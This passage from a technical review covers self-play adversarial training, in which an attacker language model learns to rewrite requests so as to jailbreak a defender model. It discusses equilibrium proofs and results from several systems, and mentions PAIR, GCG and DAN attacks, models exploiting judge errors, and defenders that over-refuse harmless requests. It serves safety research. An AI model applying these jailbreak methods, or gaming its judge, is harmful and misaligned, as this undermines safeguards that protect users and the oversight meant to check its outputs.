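| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 48.33% | 48.58% |
| CIFAR-100, unaltered | 57.32% | 59.41% |
| CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | 26.61% | 26.51% |

On CIFAR-10, AT-Field's gain under AutoAttack is 25 of 10,000 test images (0.25 points), and only 3 images with the model weights from the end of training. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, 10 of 21 methods had a standard deviation across runs of more than 0.25 points. AT-Field also needs 20% to 50% more compute for training. Accuracy on unaltered images improves more clearly, as one would expect from adding those images to the loss. Raising the weight of unaltered images in the loss from 0.1 to 0.5 increased that accuracy to 87.8%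 but reduced accuracy under AutoAttack to 40.5%.

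## What happens when the attacker is a language model trained alongside the defender?

An attack on a language model is a piece of text, so a second language model can learn to write it. Usually, the attacker gets a plain request, called a seed, that is either harmful or harmless, and rewrites it to mislead the defender. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt and replies. A judge, usually a third model, scores the exchange, and reinforcement learning makes each player's high-scoring outputs more likely. Training includes harmless seeds because a defender trained only on harmful ones could win by refusing everything.

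Both players learn gradually, so they could keep adjusting to each other without converging, as happens with linear models under alternating training. The theorems so far describe what would hold if they converged.

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) introduced Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender under different instructions. They trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 26,000 seed prompts, half of them harmful. The attacker rewrote half of the seed prompts, and the defender received the rest unchanged. A classifier called WildGuard was the judge.

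### Why an equilibrium would be safe

The theorem behind Self-RedTeam concerns a zero-sum game in which an unsafe reply earns the defender $-1$, a safe one earns between 0 and 1, and a plain refusal always earns 0. Let $V$ be the defender's average reward at a Nash equilibrium.

1. The defender can't gain by refusing everything, which would earn 0. So $V\ge0$.
2. The attacker can't gain by sending the same prompt $x$ every time. So the defender's average reward on $x$ is at least $V$.

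The average reward is therefore at least 0 on every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. If the defender always gives the same reply to a prompt, that reply must be safe.

This short proof depends on four premises:

- **Training reaches an equilibrium.** Liu and colleagues state that the theorem does not promise this.
- **The attacker can send any prompt.** In practice it has to rewrite a given seed, and it loses reward if a harmful seed becomes harmless or the reverse. The guarantee covers only the prompts within its reach.
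- **The judge is correct.** A harmful reply that the judge labels safe earns as much as a safe one.
- **The defender can always refuse,** and the judge counts a refusal as safe.

An approximate equilibrium gives a weaker guarantee. If each player could still gain up to 0.05 by switching strategies, the same two steps show only that the average reward on any prompt is at least $-0.1$. On a prompt where no safe reply earns more than 0, the defender could then give an unsafe reply 10% of the time.

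### A best response to every prompt

Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, object that a non-negative average still allows some unsafe replies. Suppose there are two prompts, a malicious one for which no safe reply earns more than 0 and a harmless one for which a helpful answer earns 1. The attacker always sends the malicious prompt, and the defender refuses it. If the harmless prompt arrived, the defender would answer helpfully 90% of the time and unsafely 10% of the time, for an average of 0.8. This is a Nash equilibrium because the attacker has no reason to switch to a prompt on which the defender earns more, and the defender loses nothing by mishandling a prompt that never arrives.

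MAGIC therefore aims for a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender gives a best response to every possible prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. Each reply then earns the highest reward available for its prompt. Since a refusal earns at least 0, every reply also earns at least 0 and is therefore safe.

This proof shows that an ideal defender is safe, and it doesn't involve the attacker. The attacker matters only during training, when it searches for prompts on which the current defender falls short of that ideal. Training corrects the defender on the prompts that the attacker sends, so good replies to other prompts depend on how well the defender generalises.

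In MAGIC, the attacker and defender are separate models. An ordinary chat model often refuses to write attacks, so Wen and colleagues first trained the attacker to imitate examples of 20 rewriting strategies. They then trained the two models in turn, switching every 15 steps.

### When always refusing is an equilibrium

*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) shows that a defender can be safe at an equilibrium merely because it refuses every prompt. Suppose the attacker sends only malicious prompts, for which no safe reply earns more than 0. A defender that refuses everything can't do better, and the attacker can't do better against it, because a refusal earns 0 on every prompt. The two are therefore at an equilibrium. The same attacker is also at an equilibrium with an "oracle" defender that refuses malicious prompts and answers all others as helpfully as possible.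 The average reward is 0 in both cases, so we can't use it to tell which defender training has found.

MAGIC's stricter equilibrium rules out a defender that always refuses, because refusing a harmless prompt is not a best response when a helpful answer gets a higher reward.

The objection also depends on a refusal earning the same on every prompt, which is true in the theorem but not in Self-RedTeam's actual training. There the defender gains or loses one amount for the safety of its reply and another for refusing or answering appropriately. MAGIC uses the same two terms, with values of 1 and 0.5, which give these rewards for the defender:

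| Prompt | Refusal | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Harmless | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

If the defender always refused, the attacker would now send harmless prompts, and the defender would gain by answering them. A perfect defender earns 1.5 on every prompt, so $V$ must be at least 1.5 at an equilibrium. The defender then averages at least 1.5 on every prompt the attacker could send, by the second step of the proof. Since 1.5 is the maximum, every reply must be the right one. So with these rewards, an ordinary Nash equilibrium excludes both the defender that always refuses and the occasional unsafe reply, as long as a perfect defender is possible and other reward terms don't interfere.

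Self-RedTeam training made some models refuse more harmless prompts, though none refused everything. After training, Qwen2.5-7B still answered 97.9% of harmless prompts written to resemble attacks. For a version of Llama 3.1 whose safety training had been removed, the figure fell from 99.2% to 80.6%.

### Shared weights and separate adapters

La Malfa and colleagues also argue that one set of weights can't serve both players well, because every update for one role changes the other. Let $g_D$ be the gradient of the defender's payoff through its replies, and $g_A$ the gradient of the attacker's payoff through its prompts. A defender step of size $\eta$ changes the attacker's payoff by about

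$$\eta\,\big(g_A^\top g_D-\|g_D\|^2\big).$$

The term $-\|g_D\|^2$ reflects the better defence and would also appear with separate weights. The term $g_A^\top g_D$ appears only because the players share weights. With $g_D=(1,0)$, $g_A=(-0.5,\,1)$ and $\eta=0.1$, the attacker's payoff falls by 0.15, compared with 0.10 for separate weights, because the step also makes the attacker worse at writing prompts.

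La Malfa and colleagues conclude that the model drifts towards "self-consistency", avoiding prompts it already handles instead of looking for harder ones. This doesn't follow from the algebra alone, since $g_A^\top g_D$ can also be positive. The two roles also receive different instructions, so one network can behave differently in each.

Their remedy, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, freezes the original model and trains a separate adapter for each role. An adapter is a small set of added weights, here about 1% to 3% of the model's size. They tested the attackers on 100 harmful requests, with GPT-5.4 as the judge.

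| Attacker | Defender | Attack success, 3B | Attack success, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Original Qwen2.5 | 18% | 9% |
| Separate adapter | Original Qwen2.5 | 35% | 24% |
| Self-RedTeam | Separate adapter | 6% | 6% |
| Separate adapter | Self-RedTeam | 17% | 18% |

The last two rows show cross-play, where each method's attacker faces the other method's defender. These results alone could reflect a strong attacker or a weak defender, but the tests against the original models show that the adapter attackers are stronger. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of sharing weights, because Self-RedTeam trains the whole model and the new method trains only adapters. A single adapter shared by both roles would be a useful control.

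A stronger attacker also didn't always produce a safer defender. At 3 billion parameters, the adapter defender beat Self-RedTeam's defender on all seven measures of resistance to harmful requests, but at 14 billion, Self-RedTeam's was better on five of the seven.

### An attacker with its own reward

AdvGame, the system from Paulus and colleagues, also uses separate models, but its game is not zero-sum. The defender should answer harmless requests and deflect harmful ones by offering safe information on a related topic. Paulus and colleagues consider a zero-sum attacker's task too easy because the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which achieves neither goal.

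Instead of a zero-sum objective, the attacker can be given the defender's two goals swapped. It is trained to make the defender comply on a harmful seed and deflect on a harmless one, so it has to make harmful requests look harmless and harmless requests look harmful. This game differs from the zero-sum game only on replies that are neither a good answer nor a good deflection, much as the margin attacker for image classifiers differs from the cross-entropy attacker only when there are more than two labels.

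The judge compares two outputs instead of scoring each one. For every seed, the attacker writes two prompts and the defender answers each one twice. The judge picks the better reply to each prompt, then picks the prompt whose better reply suits the attacker more. A prompt that changes the seed's meaning automatically loses to one that preserves it.

### A unique equilibrium for ideal policies

Each player in AdvGame also incurs a penalty for straying from a reference model, usually the model it started as. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the player's output probabilities have moved from the reference. For a prompt $x$, the defender's best response then has an exact formula:

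$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the reference model gives reply $y$, and $R$ is the defender's reward.

Paulus and colleagues derive a unique equilibrium for tabular policies, which store a separate probability for every reply to every prompt. The penalised reward is strongly concave in these probabilities, so there is exactly one best defender. Given that defender, the attacker's problem has the same form and also has exactly one solution.

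The penalty also keeps a positive probability on every prompt that the reference attacker could write, so even an ordinary Nash equilibrium requires the defender to give a best response to all of them. But unsafe replies keep a positive probability too. Suppose a safe reply has reward 1, an unsafe one has reward 0, and $\beta=0.1$. If the reference model is unsafe half the time, the equilibrium defender is unsafe about 0.0045% of the time. If the reference model is unsafe 99% of the time, the equilibrium defender is unsafe about 0.4% of the time.

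The uniqueness result doesn't apply to real language models. Their probabilities all depend on the same weights, and the reward is not concave in those weights. The proof also assumes that the defender knows which seed a prompt came from, but a real defender sees only the prompt. If a prompt could have come from either kind of seed, the best reply depends on how often the attacker writes it from each, so the defender's problem depends on the attacker's strategy, which the proof does not allow.

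### What averaging the weights does

AdvGame uses running averages of the two models' weights to generate its training prompts and replies, and it returns the averaged models at the end. Paulus and colleagues give a decay rate of 0.95, which normally means that each update keeps 95% of the old average, but their formula gives the 95% to the newest weights. They suggest that averaging stops each player from overfitting to the other's latest changes. The guarantee for averaged strategies in games like $xy$ doesn't extend to averaged weights.

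The table shows attack success on Qwen2.5-7B when Paulus and colleagues changed one part of AdvGame at a time. HarmBench and WildJailbreak are collections of harmful requests, which were disguised here using earlier attack methods. DAN contains role-playing prompts that people shared online.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
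| Judge scores each reply separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No averaging | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

Averaging and the pairwise judge mattered more than training the attacker. None of these tests changes only the reward back to zero-sum, so they don't show how much the swapped goals contribute.

The test with separate scores also shows why the theorems need a correct judge. Training rewards were higher with the judge used in that test, but the resulting defender was less safe, which suggests that the models had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. To address this problem, *TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains the judge along with the two players, on the grounds that a fixed judge becomes unreliable.

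### How the systems compare

All four research groups tested Qwen2.5-7B on WildJailbreak and also took their training seeds from it. The table shows attack success on the dataset's disguised harmful prompts and the share of its disguised harmless prompts that the trained model answered.

| Tested by | Attack success, original | Attack success, Self-RedTeam | Attack success, new system | Harmless answered, Self-RedTeam | Harmless answered, new system |
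|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 86.4% | 48.9% | – | 97.9% | – |
| La Malfa and colleagues (adapters) | 89.7% | 72.6% | 75.6% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| Wen and colleagues (MAGIC) | 70.1% | 44.2% | 19.8% | 98.0% | 96.8% |
| Paulus and colleagues (AdvGame) | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% | 98.4% | 94.4% |

The original model's score varies by 20 points because the groups used different judges and settings, so only figures in the same row are comparable. MAGIC and AdvGame both reduced attack success far more than Self-RedTeam did, and the models they trained answered slightly fewer harmless prompts. This drop can be much larger on other models. AdvGame lowered the share of harmless prompts that Llama 3.1 answered from 98.8% to 69.9%.

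Attacks from outside the game are a harder test, because they adapt to the finished defender. For Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame reduced the success rate of PAIR, which repeatedly rewords a request, from 45.0% to 7.2%. GCG, which uses gradients to find often unreadable strings, still succeeded 25.3% of the time, slightly more than the 23.4% it achieved against Self-RedTeam. AdvGame's attacker writes natural language, so it is largely unable to produce such strings. Multi-turn attacks also remain difficult to defend against. In Wen and colleagues' test, where the attack could try ten strategies on each request, MAGIC lowered the success rate only from 94.9% to 85.4%.

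### Cycling, collapse and loss of diversity

Wen and colleagues looked for progress by saving attackers and defenders at several stages of training and testing them against one another. If play were cycling, a later defender might become weak again against an earlier attacker. They report instead that the attacker improved early on, the defender caught up, and the game gradually stabilised. They call this an equilibrium, but the results could also have stabilised because the attacker had stopped finding new kinds of attack.

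Attackers tend to run out of variety. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. However, in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues found that attacks tended to lose variety even when both players kept learning, and two published remedies didn't prevent it. They used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task, whereas Self-RedTeam uses a different algorithm, so a changing opponent may not be enough by itself to keep attacks varied.

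GRPO also works poorly when one player gets too far ahead, because it scores each attempt relative to its group's average. If every attack in a group fails equally badly, the attacker gets no training signal from them. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore trained the attacker alone first, to keep the defender from dominating. Paulus and colleagues saw large fluctuations when they used GRPO in AdvGame. On Llama 3.1, that version reduced attack success on WildJailbreak to 1.5%, but the trained model answered only 45.6% of the harmless prompts.

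Training with separate adapters can fail more visibly. La Malfa and colleagues report that some runs became unstable and the models produced nonsense, typically a long row of exclamation marks.

A defender trained against a weak or unchanging attacker can look better than it is if only attack success is measured, because it may also refuse harmless requests. When Wen and colleagues froze MAGIC's attacker after its initial training, attack success on WildJailbreak was 12.7%, lower than with the full method. But the defender answered only 81.2% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, compared with 94.5% under the full method. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026), which trains adapters for attacks over several turns, reports refusals of harmless requests alongside attack success for this reason.

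OpenAI has used a larger version of the game to train its production models. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained one attacker against a varied population of defenders that were learning at the same time, so that it would not overfit to a single opponent. The attacker gets a reward for causing a valid failure, and the defenders get one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. Wallace and colleagues report that training was stable and that the attacker kept changing its strategies as the defenders improved. The resulting attacker found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series, including models trained against earlier versions of the attacker.
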